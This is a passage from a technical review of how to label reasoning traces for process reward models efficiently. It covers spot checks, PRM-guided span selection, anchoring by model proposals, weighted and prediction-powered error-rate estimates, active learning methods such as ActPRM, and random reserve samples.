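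The result provides only limited support for spot checks because each of the three annotators kept a different random half of the clauses, so about 87.5% of the clauses still had at least one judgment. A project with one annotator per trace would leave half the steps unjudged and should expect a weaker correlation.

The simulation also doesn't measure time, because the annotators had already read everything. In a separate test on deliberately altered summaries, annotators took a median of 41 seconds per clause overall but 116 seconds on the first five, while they were still learning the source. Halving the number of clauses would therefore save much less than half of the work. Highlighting the relevant source passages cut the median for the first five clauses to 60 seconds when researchers marked the passages by hand, and to 85 when a model chose them. Over all the clauses, the model's highlights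 saved no time, and almost all of the annotators questioned afterward said they had needed to read the whole source.

Krishna and colleagues tested partial annotation on summaries with many errors, and they warn that it may fail to reveal problems in summaries with very few. Their warning applies to long traces from strong models, which may have only one or two errors in hundreds of steps.

Reasoning steps also differ from the clauses of a summary because they depend on earlier steps, which may be wrong. An annotator can compare each clause of a summary with a fixed source, and an error in one clause doesn't make the next one wrong. A summary is still fairly good if 95% of its clauses are faithful, but a proof can fail even when 95% of its steps are correct.

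### Spot checks on reasoning traces

No published study appears to have compared spot checks of reasoning traces with full labels of the same traces. Researchers could repeat Krishna and colleagues' simulation on DeltaBench, the dataset by He and colleagues, because people labeled every section in it. The simulation would show how much accuracy is lost by checking only a sample, but not how well people judge a section when they haven't read the others.

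The published checks test labels that a model has already made. For *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026), a person reviewed 180 responses in which GPT had named a first wrong step. The reviewer read that step, searched the text before it for errors, and agreed with GPT in 93.9% of cases. This is closer to the stop-at-first rule than to a spot check of steps, because the reviewer skipped only the text after the proposed error. The agreement rate may be too high because the reviewer already knew which step GPT had named.

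### Letting a model choose the spans

If the aim is to find errors, annotators can do better than a random draw by starting with the sections that a PRM scores lowest. He and colleagues measured how well this works on DeltaBench. Let $S_k$ be the $k$ lowest-scored sections of a trace and $W$ the set of sections that people marked as wrong. The hit rate is

$$\text{HitRate@}k=\frac{|S_k\cap W|}{\min(k,|W|)}$$

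The denominator is the largest number of wrong sections that $k$ picks could contain, so a perfect ranking always scores 100%.

A random choice of $k$ sections out of $n$ contains $k|W|/n$ wrong ones on average. Dividing by the same denominator gives an expected hit rate of

$$\frac{\max(k,|W|)}{n}$$

The random baseline therefore depends on how many sections are wrong. The table gives this baseline in two cases for a trace with 16 sections, the DeltaBench average.

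| Sections read | Best PRM (Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B) | Other five PRMs | Random, 1 wrong section | Random, 5 wrong sections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 9–41% | 6% | 31% |
| 3 | 69% | 43–63% | 19% | 31% |
| 5 | 83% | 65–76% | 31% | 31% |

The best PRM clearly beats chance in both cases. But the true baseline is probably higher than the table suggests, because the traces range from 2 to 53 sections, and reading five sections finds every error in a trace that has five or fewer. This may partly explain why even the PRM that scored 9% with one section reached 65% with five. In the 40-step example, four of the eight sections are wrong, so a random pick has a 50% hit rate and a PRM with 49% would be no better.

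An annotator can also have a high hit rate without finding most of the errors. If eight sections are wrong and the annotator reads the five lowest-scored sections, four of which are wrong, the hit rate is 80%, but half of the wrong sections remain unread.

The same PRM was much worse at deciding which sections were wrong than at ranking them. With a cutoff one standard deviation below its average score, it caught 30% of the wrong sections, and 35% of the sections it flagged were wrong. It is more useful for choosing where to look in a trace known to have failed, and DeltaBench consists mostly of such traces. In an ordinary collection, annotators would also read the five lowest-scored sections of every error-free trace.

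Results on one kind of material may not hold on another. *ARBOR* tested this PRM on logic puzzles, an arithmetic game and planning tasks, again by taking its lowest-scored steps. Annotators confirmed only 9% of them as unsupported deductions, compared with 78% of the steps that *ARBOR* flagged. *ARBOR* has a large advantage on these tasks because it records what the model has established and checks each new step against the puzzle's exact rules, which is possible only when a program can work out what follows from the earlier steps. The PRM, by contrast, was trained on mathematics. Still, a project that plans to read only low-scored spans should first fully label a few of its own traces and measure the hit rate on them.

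### Whether proposals sway the annotators

A language model can also read the whole trace and propose regions in words. In *SearchAuditor*, Claude Opus 4.6 did this with access to the correct answer, and gave a short reason and an error category for each region. Annotators checked the proposals before they settled the labels.

Proposals are quick to produce, but they aren't good enough to use without a person. When the newer Claude Opus 4.8 audited the runs in a single pass without the correct answer, it took about 46 seconds per run and named an acceptable step 47% of the time. Proposals may also anchor annotators, who tend to stay close to a suggestion they have already seen. *SearchAuditor* did not test the model that made the proposals, so that model couldn't benefit from labels it had influenced. But Claude Opus 4.8 was one of the three models tested, and related models may share habits.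 GPT-5.5 performed best, which is mildly reassuring. The study can't measure how much the proposals swayed annotators, because each run had only one annotator and every run was labeled with proposals.

Qi and colleagues checked for anchoring. Their annotators saw proposals from three models, and the researchers counted how often each model's proposal matched the final human label. They separately report how often the same models picked out the labeled step when given no details of the failure.

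| Material | Model | Match when annotators saw its proposal | Match in the later test, without failure details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.5% | 45.3% |
| Tool use | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.8% | 52.5% |
| Tool use | GPT-5.4 | 53.2% | 41.5% |
| Coding | Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.8% | 17.4% |
| Coding | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31.4% | 17.4% |
| Coding | GPT-5.4 | 55.8% | 10.5% |

Qi and colleagues point out that the match varies a lot and that no single model consistently determined the labels. This rules out annotators simply copying one model, but they could still have picked whichever of the three proposals looked best without searching for a fourth possibility. It would be more informative to know how often the final label matched none of the three.

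The gap between the two columns is no better as evidence. The models may have matched more often as proposers because annotators followed their proposals, or because the models had information about which tests or requirements had failed. For GPT-5.4 on coding, the gap is 45 points, and the study doesn't show how much of it is due to each.

A control group would show whether seeing the proposals raises the match rate. The project would generate proposals for every run, randomly assign each run to annotators who see them or annotators who don't, and compare the two groups' match rates. With 100 runs in each group, a difference between 75% and 60% would be about 2.3 standard errors, enough to take seriously. The unassisted runs cost more to label, but they also reveal errors that the models never propose.

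Telling annotators that a span looks suspicious can bias them even without a specific proposal. In *Generalizable Error Modeling for Search Relevance Data Annotation Tasks*, Peters, Hashemi and Rae (2023) studied audits of human ratings of search results, in which a model predicted which ratings were wrong. They warn that auditors who know the most suspicious items come first may judge those items too harshly. They advise letting the model choose the items but showing them in random order, without the scores. Spot checks of reasoning traces could do the same, with some randomly chosen spans mixed in.

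### Getting an unbiased error rate from chosen spans

Peters and colleagues also show that a good ranking helps auditors find errors faster but biases estimates of the error rate. On ratings for music searches, auditors who followed the ranking needed about 3,000 checks to catch 80% of the errors, instead of about 5,000 in random order. About 10% of all ratings were wrong, but among the first 100 that the model picked, more than 40% were, so anyone who took those 100 as typical would have overestimated the error rate more than fourfold. They leave correcting this bias to future research.

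Survey statisticians already have a correction for cases like this, provided that the project selects steps with known probabilities. If step $i$ has probability $\pi_i$ of selection, and $y_i$ is 1 when the annotator finds it wrong and 0 otherwise, the estimated error rate over all $N$ steps is

$$\hat p_{\text{weighted}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{sample}}\frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

Under inverse-probability weighting, a sampled step that had a 1 in 90 chance of selection counts 90 times, because it represents 90 steps like it.

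Suppose a project has 1,000 traces of 40 steps each, 40,000 in total, and a PRM flags 4,000 steps as suspicious. Annotators check 400 flagged steps and find 160 wrong. They also check 400 of the 36,000 unflagged steps and find 10 wrong. The unweighted error rate is 170 out of 800, or 21%. With weights, each flagged error counts 10 times and each unflagged error 90 times, which gives 1,600 + 900 = 2,500 wrong steps, or 6.25% of the 40,000.

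The 10 errors among the steps the PRM did not flag account for more than a third of the estimated total and about 90% of the uncertainty. Reviewers should focus on flagged steps when the goal is to repair errors, since they find 16 times as many per check there, but should shift some of that time to unflagged steps when the goal is to estimate the error rate.

Prediction-powered inference starts from the other end. The machine scores every step, and people check a purely random sample to find out how far the machine is off. If $f_i$ is the machine's score for step $i$ and people check $n$ steps, the estimate is

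$$\hat p_{\text{PPI}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{sample}}(y_i-f_i)$$

The first term is the error rate implied by the machine's flags, which is 10% in the example. The second is the average correction. Suppose a random sample of 800 steps contains 80 flagged steps, of which 32 are wrong, and 720 unflagged steps, of which 18 are wrong. The machine raised 48 false flags and missed 18 errors, so the correction is (18 − 48)/800, or −3.75 percentage points, and the estimate is again 6.25%.

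The two methods differ in precision. The margins below treat the steps as independent.

| Method, with 800 human checks | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 400 flagged and 400 unflagged steps, plain average | 21.25% | Biased |
| The same steps, with weights | 6.25% | ±1.5 points |
| Random sample, ignoring the machine | 6.25% | ±1.7 points |
| Random sample, corrected flags | 6.25% | ±2.0 points |
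| Random sample, corrected probabilities | 6.25% | ±1.5 points |

The fourth row shows that adding machine labels can make an estimate less precise. The flags are wrong so often that the corrections vary more than the human verdicts do. The last row replaces the flags with realistic probabilities, 0.40 for a flagged step and 0.025 for an unflagged one, which a project could estimate from an earlier labeled batch. With these probabilities, the machine's scores improve the estimate, but only slightly. A grader that mislabeled only 1% of steps would shrink the margin to about 0.7 points, which would otherwise take almost six times as many human checks.

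Both methods require every step to have some chance of being sampled. If annotators read only the regions a model proposes, all other steps have a selection probability of zero, and weighting cannot correct for errors there. Even a modest number of random checks outside the proposals solves this. Both methods also assume the human verdicts are correct. If annotators judge spans in isolation and miss inherited errors, more checks only give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity, which in the 40-step example is 5% instead of 40%.

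## Choosing which traces to grade

The designs so far reduce the work of grading each trace. A project can also grade fewer traces by picking the ones likely to improve a PRM most. In active learning, the current PRM scores a pool of unlabeled traces, and a rule selects some of them for people or a stronger model to label. The developers then retrain the PRM. In experiments with models as labelers, this cut the number of labeled traces by at least half. None of those experiments measured human time, and the selected traces may well take longer to grade.

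The simplest selection method doesn't require a PRM. To get the most from their annotation budget, Uesato and colleagues collected step labels only on problems where the model's most common answer was wrong, with three solutions per problem. After cleaning, their labels covered 530 of the 7,118 training problems.

### Convincing wrong answers

For the main phase of PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues used a PRM to choose the solutions as well. They repeated this procedure ten times:

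1. Sample many solutions to each problem.
2. Score each solution with the current best PRM, by multiplying its probabilities that the individual steps are correct.
3. Remove the solutions with the right final answer and show labelers the highest-scored ones that remain.
4. Retrain the PRM on all the labels collected so far.

Lightman and colleagues call the selected solutions "convincing wrong-answer" solutions. Each has a high score but a wrong answer, so the PRM must have scored at least one step incorrectly, and the label shows where. Labeling a solution with an obvious error would improve the PRM little, because the PRM already gives that step a low score. They tried selecting the top solutions for each problem and selecting the top solutions across the whole dataset. The second method gives some problems more labels than others.

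The 40-step trace passes the filter because its answer is wrong. Suppose the PRM gives 0.30 to step 12 and 0.95 to every other step, for a product of 0.04. Another wrong 40-step solution with 0.95 at every step scores 0.13, so labelers would see that one first. The 40-step trace would move up only if the PRM failed to detect the double count.

Multiplying the step scores also favors short solutions. If every step scores 0.95, a 10-step solution scores 0.60 and a 40-step solution scores 0.13. The selected solutions are therefore quicker to read, but a project that wants labels on long traces would have to correct for this bias, for example by ranking each trace only against others of similar length.

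### The 2.6-fold estimate

Lightman and colleagues couldn't afford to repeat the human data collection without selection, so they tested selection using a model in place of human labelers. They trained a small PRM, the selector, on one solution per problem and used it to score 1,000 more per problem. For each problem, 80% of the solutions they selected were the highest-scoring ones with wrong answers, and the other 20% were the highest-scoring of the rest, whatever their answer. Their large PRM labeled the selected solutions, and they trained new small PRMs on the labels.

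They compared the slopes of the lines fitted to the results with and without selection, and estimated that selection made labeling about 2.6 times as data-efficient. A project would then need about 38% as many labeled solutions for the same result. The 2.6 estimate summarizes results across a range of dataset sizes, and they give no margin of error.

The gain seemed to shrink at the largest size, 200 solutions per problem, where the PRM scored slightly below the trend. Lightman and colleagues' best explanation is that the selected set was less diverse, because 200 is a large share of the 1,000 solutions available. A project that labels a fifth of its pool will therefore probably get less than the full benefit.

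"Let's Verify Step by Step" also tried retraining the selector as labels came in. The process was unstable for undiagnosed reasons, and the resulting PRMs were no better than those from a fixed selector. Yet the collection of PRM800K did retrain the PRM between rounds, so the 2.6-fold estimate comes from a simpler procedure than the one used with human labelers.

The 2.6x advantage is also measured in solutions labeled rather than hours spent. The large PRM labels subtle and obvious mistakes equally quickly, but people take longer on subtle ones. If people took 2.6 times as long to label a selected solution as a random one, selection would save no labeling time.

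### ActPRM and uncertain traces

ActPRM, an active learning method from Duan and colleagues, selects traces the PRM is unsure about and needs no answer key. It estimates uncertainty from how much the models in an ensemble disagree. To save computation, the models share one language model and differ only in a small final layer, called a head. Each head starts from different random values, and a penalty during training keeps it near those values so that the heads don't all become alike. Performance improved with the number of heads up to about 32.

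For each step $t$, the heads give probabilities that the step is correct, with mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$. The first predicted error, $e$, is the first step with $\mu_t$ below 0.5, or the last step if there is none. The method selects a trace for labeling if, at any step $t \le e$,

$$\max(\mu_t,\,1-\mu_t) < 0.95 \quad\text{or}\quad \sigma_t > 0.005$$

The first test finds steps where the average prediction is not confident either way (aleatoric uncertainty). The second finds steps where the heads disagree (epistemic uncertainty). Using both worked better than using either alone. Steps after the first predicted error don't count, because Duan and colleagues don't train on labels for those steps.

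If the mean is 0.30 at step 12 of the 40-step trace, the PRM predicts an error there with only 70% confidence, so the method selects the trace. If every head instead gives every step 0.99, the method skips the trace and the PRM is never trained on the double count. Lightman and colleagues' rule would rank that same trace near the top, because the PRM scores it highly but its final answer doesn't match the answer key.

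Duan and colleagues generated one solution to each of 100,000 problems and had the reasoning model QwQ-32B label the solutions. A PRM trained on all the labels reached an F1 of 0.673 on ProcessBench. ActPRM matched that with half the labels, while random selection scored 0.033 lower with the same number. After going through the whole pool, ActPRM had used 62.5% of the labels and reached 0.680.

The PRM in this test chose each batch and then trained on it, so continually updating the selector doesn't have to cause the instability that Lightman and colleagues saw. The thresholds came from a search over 12 combinations scored on ProcessBench itself, so the best result is somewhat optimistic. But most of the other combinations also beat random selection at the same budget, so the search probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

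They then applied the trained PRM to 1,061,763 new traces and kept 563,030 (53%) for labeling, although the paper's abstract gives the share as 60%. Further training on these labels raised the score to 75.0, compared with 73.5 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. They estimate their annotation cost at 6% of that model's.

Most of the difference in generated tokens comes from the labeling method rather than from selection. The labels for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B required eight continuations from every step as well as a judge's verdict, which comes to about 24,000 tokens per trace by Duan and colleagues' formula. One verdict from QwQ-32B takes about 1,900. Labeling every trace in both of their pools with QwQ-32B would have taken about 11% as many tokens as the older method, so selection accounts for the drop from 11% to 6%.

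A better test of selection compares equal numbers of traces. Duan and colleagues continued training on either 256,000 selected traces or 256,000 random traces from the whole pool, using the same labeler for both. The selected traces gave clearly better results. The comparison may understate the benefit of selection, because about half of the random traces would also have passed the selection rule.

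A model produced all these labels, so any saving in human grading time is inferred. The PRM's training loss was also consistently higher on the selected traces, which Duan and colleagues interpret as a sign that these traces are harder. People may also take longer to grade traces that are hard for a PRM.

**Selection on long traces.** The rule may also select nearly every trace when traces are long, because one uncertain step is enough. The traces averaged 8.8 steps. If every step were equally and independently likely to be uncertain, a 53% selection rate would imply a chance of about 8% per step. The rule would then select 35% of 5-step traces, 72% of 15-step traces and 97% of 40-step traces. Uncertain steps probably cluster, which would lower the last figure, but a project with long traces would still need looser thresholds or a different rule, such as ranking traces by their share of uncertain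 steps.

**Variety of problems.** Duan and colleagues also found that a PRM trained on the 100,000 traces, each from a different problem, scored higher than one trained on a much larger number of PRM800K traces from about 12,000 problems (67.3 against 57.5). They conclude that variety of problems matters more than the number of step labels. The two sets also differ in who labeled them and which model wrote the solutions, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of variety. Still, spreading labels over more problems adds little work if annotators can understand each new problem quickly.

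### Other selection rules

In *Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation*, Han, Buntine and Shareghi (2026) select traces by the uncertainty of the model that wrote them. Three models each wrote 32 solutions to each of 3,500 competition problems. From each set of 32, the researchers kept the two most uncertain solutions with right answers and the six most uncertain with wrong ones. After filtering and automatic labeling, a PRM trained on the resulting 40,000 solutions scored 40.3 on ProcessBench. A PRM trained on solutions chosen to be least similar to one another scored 36.7. The researchers didn't train a PRM on randomly chosen solutions, so the experiment doesn't show that selecting by uncertainty beats selecting at random.

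Their uncertainty score also has a problem. If $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to token $i$ of an $n$-token solution, the published formula amounts to

$$u=-\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\ln z_i,\qquad z_i=\frac{p_i}{\sum_j p_j}$$

This score reaches its maximum, $\ln n$, when every token has the same probability, even if that probability is 1. A 400-token solution in which every token had probability 1 therefore scores 5.99, while a 200-token solution can't exceed 5.30, however low its token probabilities were. If the code follows the formula, the method largely selects long solutions.

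Han and colleagues also label every step correct, without checking, when a solution reaches the right answer. Zheng and colleagues had people label solutions to problems from the same dataset, MATH, and 18.8% of those with right answers contained a wrong step. The rate could be higher among solutions chosen for uncertainty.

For problems that include images, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, rank traces by their labels. If a share $p$ of a trace's steps is labeled correct, and $R$ is the average success rate of continuations from those steps, the score is

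$$\left(p(1-p)+\alpha\right)R$$

where $\alpha$ is a small constant. The score favors traces that mix right and wrong steps and whose positive labels look reliable. With one base model, the top 10% of 565,000 traces trained a PRM as good as the full set did (65.5 against 65.1), while a random 10% gave 62.9. A second base model needed about 25%. Some of these differences may be noise, because a random 10% beat a random 15% by two points on the second model.

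This method reduces training but not labeling, because it needs the step labels to choose traces. Its most useful result for annotators may be that selecting a random quarter of the traces lost only 1.1 to 1.8 points. Before building a selector, a project could check whether it has more traces than it needs.

Two other methods from 2026 choose which questions people should label with correct answers for reinforcement learning. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, use the model's most common answer as a provisional label and obtain true answers for 20% of the questions, trying to pick those where a wrong label would distort training most. In a preliminary experiment, correcting wrong labels at random didn't prevent training from collapsing, while correcting the most distorting ones gave the largest improvement. That experiment used the true answers to choose which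 labels to correct, so the practical method has to predict the distortion with small classifiers. *Smart Picks in the Dark* (2026) uses the number of turning points in a model's trace as a sign of uncertainty and sends 29.3% of questions to annotators. Either approach could reduce the cost of outcome labels where there is no answer key, but neither selects traces for step labeling.

### Minutes instead of traces

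Most research on active learning measures annotation cost by the number of items labeled. *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning* (2023) points out that simulations treat every item as equally quick to label, although items that are hard for a model are often hard for people too. *A Survey of Active Learning for Natural Language Processing* (2022) concludes that actual annotation time is probably the best measure.

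The few studies that timed annotators suggest that selection strategies can favor items that take longer to label. In *dopanim* (2024), a dataset of easily confused animals, the images that an uncertainty rule selected took people almost a second longer on average than random ones. *Transfer and Active Learning for Dissonance Detection* (2023) timed annotators on 300 short texts per selection strategy. The strategy that found the most examples of the rare target class also selected texts that took longer to label and that annotators rated as harder. Neither study measured how much longer selected reasoning traces take to grade than random ones, and the time per item can vary much more for traces, as it did for Pandit and colleagues' olympiad solutions.

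Suppose a project has 100 traces. The PRM is confident about 50 of them, which take 30 minutes each to grade, and uncertain about the other 50, which take 90 minutes each. Grading everything takes 25 + 75 = 100 hours. Grading only the uncertain half takes 75 hours, so a 50% cut in traces saves 25% of the time. In general, if the project selects a share $s$ of the traces and each takes $r$ times as long as a skipped one, the share of the original time it still spends is

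$$\frac{sr}{sr+1-s}$$

The table applies this to a selected half. The last column shows how many of 100 random traces annotators could grade in the same time.

| Time per selected trace, relative to a skipped one | Time saved | Random traces for the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 50 |
| 1.5 times | 40% | 60 |
| 2 times | 33% | 67 |
| 3 times | 25% | 75 |
| 5 times | 17% | 83 |

A fair test would compare 50 selected traces with the number of random traces in the last column, not with 50 random ones. ActPRM would probably keep some advantage. Random selection scored about 0.640 with half the labels and reached 0.673 only with all of them, so it presumably scored somewhere in between with 75%.

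The true ratio could be well below three. On the olympiad-level Omni-MATH problems, Zheng and colleagues' flawed solutions averaged 8.6 steps and their sound ones 7.4. Their agreement figures also imply that annotators needed about 3.8 people to reach agreement on a flawed solution and 3.3 on a sound one. A flawed solution therefore takes 35% more reading if every annotator reads to the end. Agent logs may show a similar pattern, as *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) cites earlier work in which longer runs were often associated with failure.

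Under the stop-at-first rule, selecting flawed traces can even reduce the annotation time per trace. This helps Lightman and colleagues' filter, since nearly every solution it selects contains an error. It helps ActPRM less, because an uncertain trace may be sound, and the annotator then has to read all of it, including the passages that are hard to judge.

A project can find its own ratio by timing annotators on a few dozen selected and random traces, and then rank traces by expected benefit per minute. For example, a trace with an uncertainty score of 0.3 that should take 15 minutes has twice as much uncertainty per minute as a trace with a score of 0.6 that should take an hour.

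### Limits of a wrong-answer filter

A wrong-answer filter needs a reference answer, which open-ended questions and most written proofs don't have. It also never selects a trace that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning. The physics set of *The Answer Is Not the Argument* has 24 such traces out of 237, which make up 22% of its flawed traces.

The share it misses depends on the problems. Zheng and colleagues had people label equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong answers from each source. All the solutions came from open models from 2024 or earlier.

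| Source of problems | Right-answer solutions with a wrong step | Share of all flawed solutions that the filter would miss |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 3.5% | 3% |
| MATH (competition) | 18.8% | 16% |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% | 24% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad) | 51.8% | 34% |

Newer models make fewer such errors on some material. On the engineering problems in *EngTrace* (2025), an automatic check found arithmetic slips in 0.6% to 14.3% of the correct answers from five recent models. The check doesn't detect a misstated rule that happens to give the right number, so the full rate of faulty reasoning is probably higher.

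Grading only traces with wrong answers can miss a larger share of flawed traces as models improve, because wrong answers become rarer. Suppose a model answers 95% of questions correctly, and 5% of those correct answers rest on faulty reasoning. Then 4.75% of all traces reach a right answer through flawed reasoning and 5% reach a wrong answer, so this filter misses nearly half of the flawed traces. It also leaves few traces to choose from.

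Including a 20% share of other solutions, as Lightman and colleagues did in their simulated test, doesn't solve this. Those are the most convincing solutions left over, and a right-answer solution that the PRM rates highly is probably sound. A project looking for faulty reasoning behind right answers would do better to select right-answer traces with low or uncertain PRM scores.

Errors in the answer key cause the opposite problem. In the physics study, the researchers examined 99 questions and found 16 with wrong or unphysical reference answers. If the key is wrong, the filter treats a correct solution as a failure, and a good PRM ranks that solution near the top. Suppose 500 of 1,000 solutions to a problem are right and the automatic grader mistakenly marks five of them wrong. Those five are only about 1% of the apparent failures, but they could easily fill the first five places in the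 ranking. Lightman and colleagues mention grading errors as one reason some correct solutions reached their labelers. Annotators therefore need a way to report that a selected trace contains no error, and several such reports on one problem suggest a bad key.

### Selected traces and error rates

Selected traces can't be used to estimate how often a model makes mistakes. Few of the solutions labeled in the main phase of PRM800K ended correctly because the filter selected for wrong answers, so their success rate doesn't measure GPT-4's ability. A selected set is also a poor test of the PRM used to select it, because many of its cases were chosen to target that PRM's weaknesses.

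*On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) shows that the distortion can help training when a large neural network learns from relatively little data, and offers weights that remove the distortion when it does harm. Those weights, like the ones described for spot checks, can't help a project that always takes the top-ranked traces, because the other traces then have no chance of selection.

One solution is to oversample the interesting traces without excluding the others. *Harness-Bench* (2026), which compares software that runs AI agents, sampled 80 runs for each combination of model and software, 20 with full credit and 60 without. It kept the selection probabilities, so the same kind of weighting can correct for the extra failures.

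Statisticians have also worked out how to divide the labels between such groups, known as strata. Under Neyman allocation, which *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) adapts to language models, the number of labels $n_h$ for group $h$ is proportional to

$$N_h\sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$$

where $N_h$ is the size of the group and $p_h$ its share of flawed traces, estimated in advance. Suppose a PRM marks 2,000 of 10,000 traces as suspicious. If 60% of those and 5% of the rest are flawed, the overall rate is 16%. With 400 labels, the rule assigns 144 to the suspicious group and 256 to the rest, and the 95% margin is ±2.7 points. A purely random 400 would give ±3.6 points, and matching the smaller margin would take about 725 random traces. This allocation gives far more labels to unsuspicious traces than a project would choose for training, so the two purposes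 still compete for the same budget.

### A random reserve sample

The simplest remedy is to set aside some traces at random before any selection takes place. *Metric Match* (2026), a study of how to check model graders against people, notes that researchers typically correct a grader's bias with a random subset that people have labeled. For reasoning traces, a project could do this as follows:

1. Draw the reserve from all the traces, including those with right answers.
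2. Mix it with the selected traces, so that annotators don't know which are which.
3. Record the time for every trace, and have annotators read the reserve traces to the end.
4. Keep the reserve out of the PRM's training data.
5. Draw a new reserve whenever the model that writes the traces changes.

Suppose the budget is 500 traces and 100 go into the reserve. If 16% of all traces are flawed, the reserve estimates that rate to within about 7 percentage points. If faulty reasoning behind right answers is as common as in the physics set, the reserve should contain about ten cases that a wrong-answer filter would have missed. The reserve also shows how much longer selected traces take to grade and how often the PRM is confident and wrong. An error type that affects 5% of traces would almost certainly appear in the reserve at least once, but one that affects 1% would have only a 63% chance of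 appearing.

The reserve reduces training value somewhat. If a selected trace is worth 2.6 random ones, the 400 that remain are worth 1,040 random traces, compared with 1,300 if the project had used its whole budget on selection. Still, 1,040 is about twice what 500 random traces would provide. If the recorded times show that a selected trace takes twice as long to grade as a random one, the advantage is much smaller, and the project can move more of its budget to random traces.
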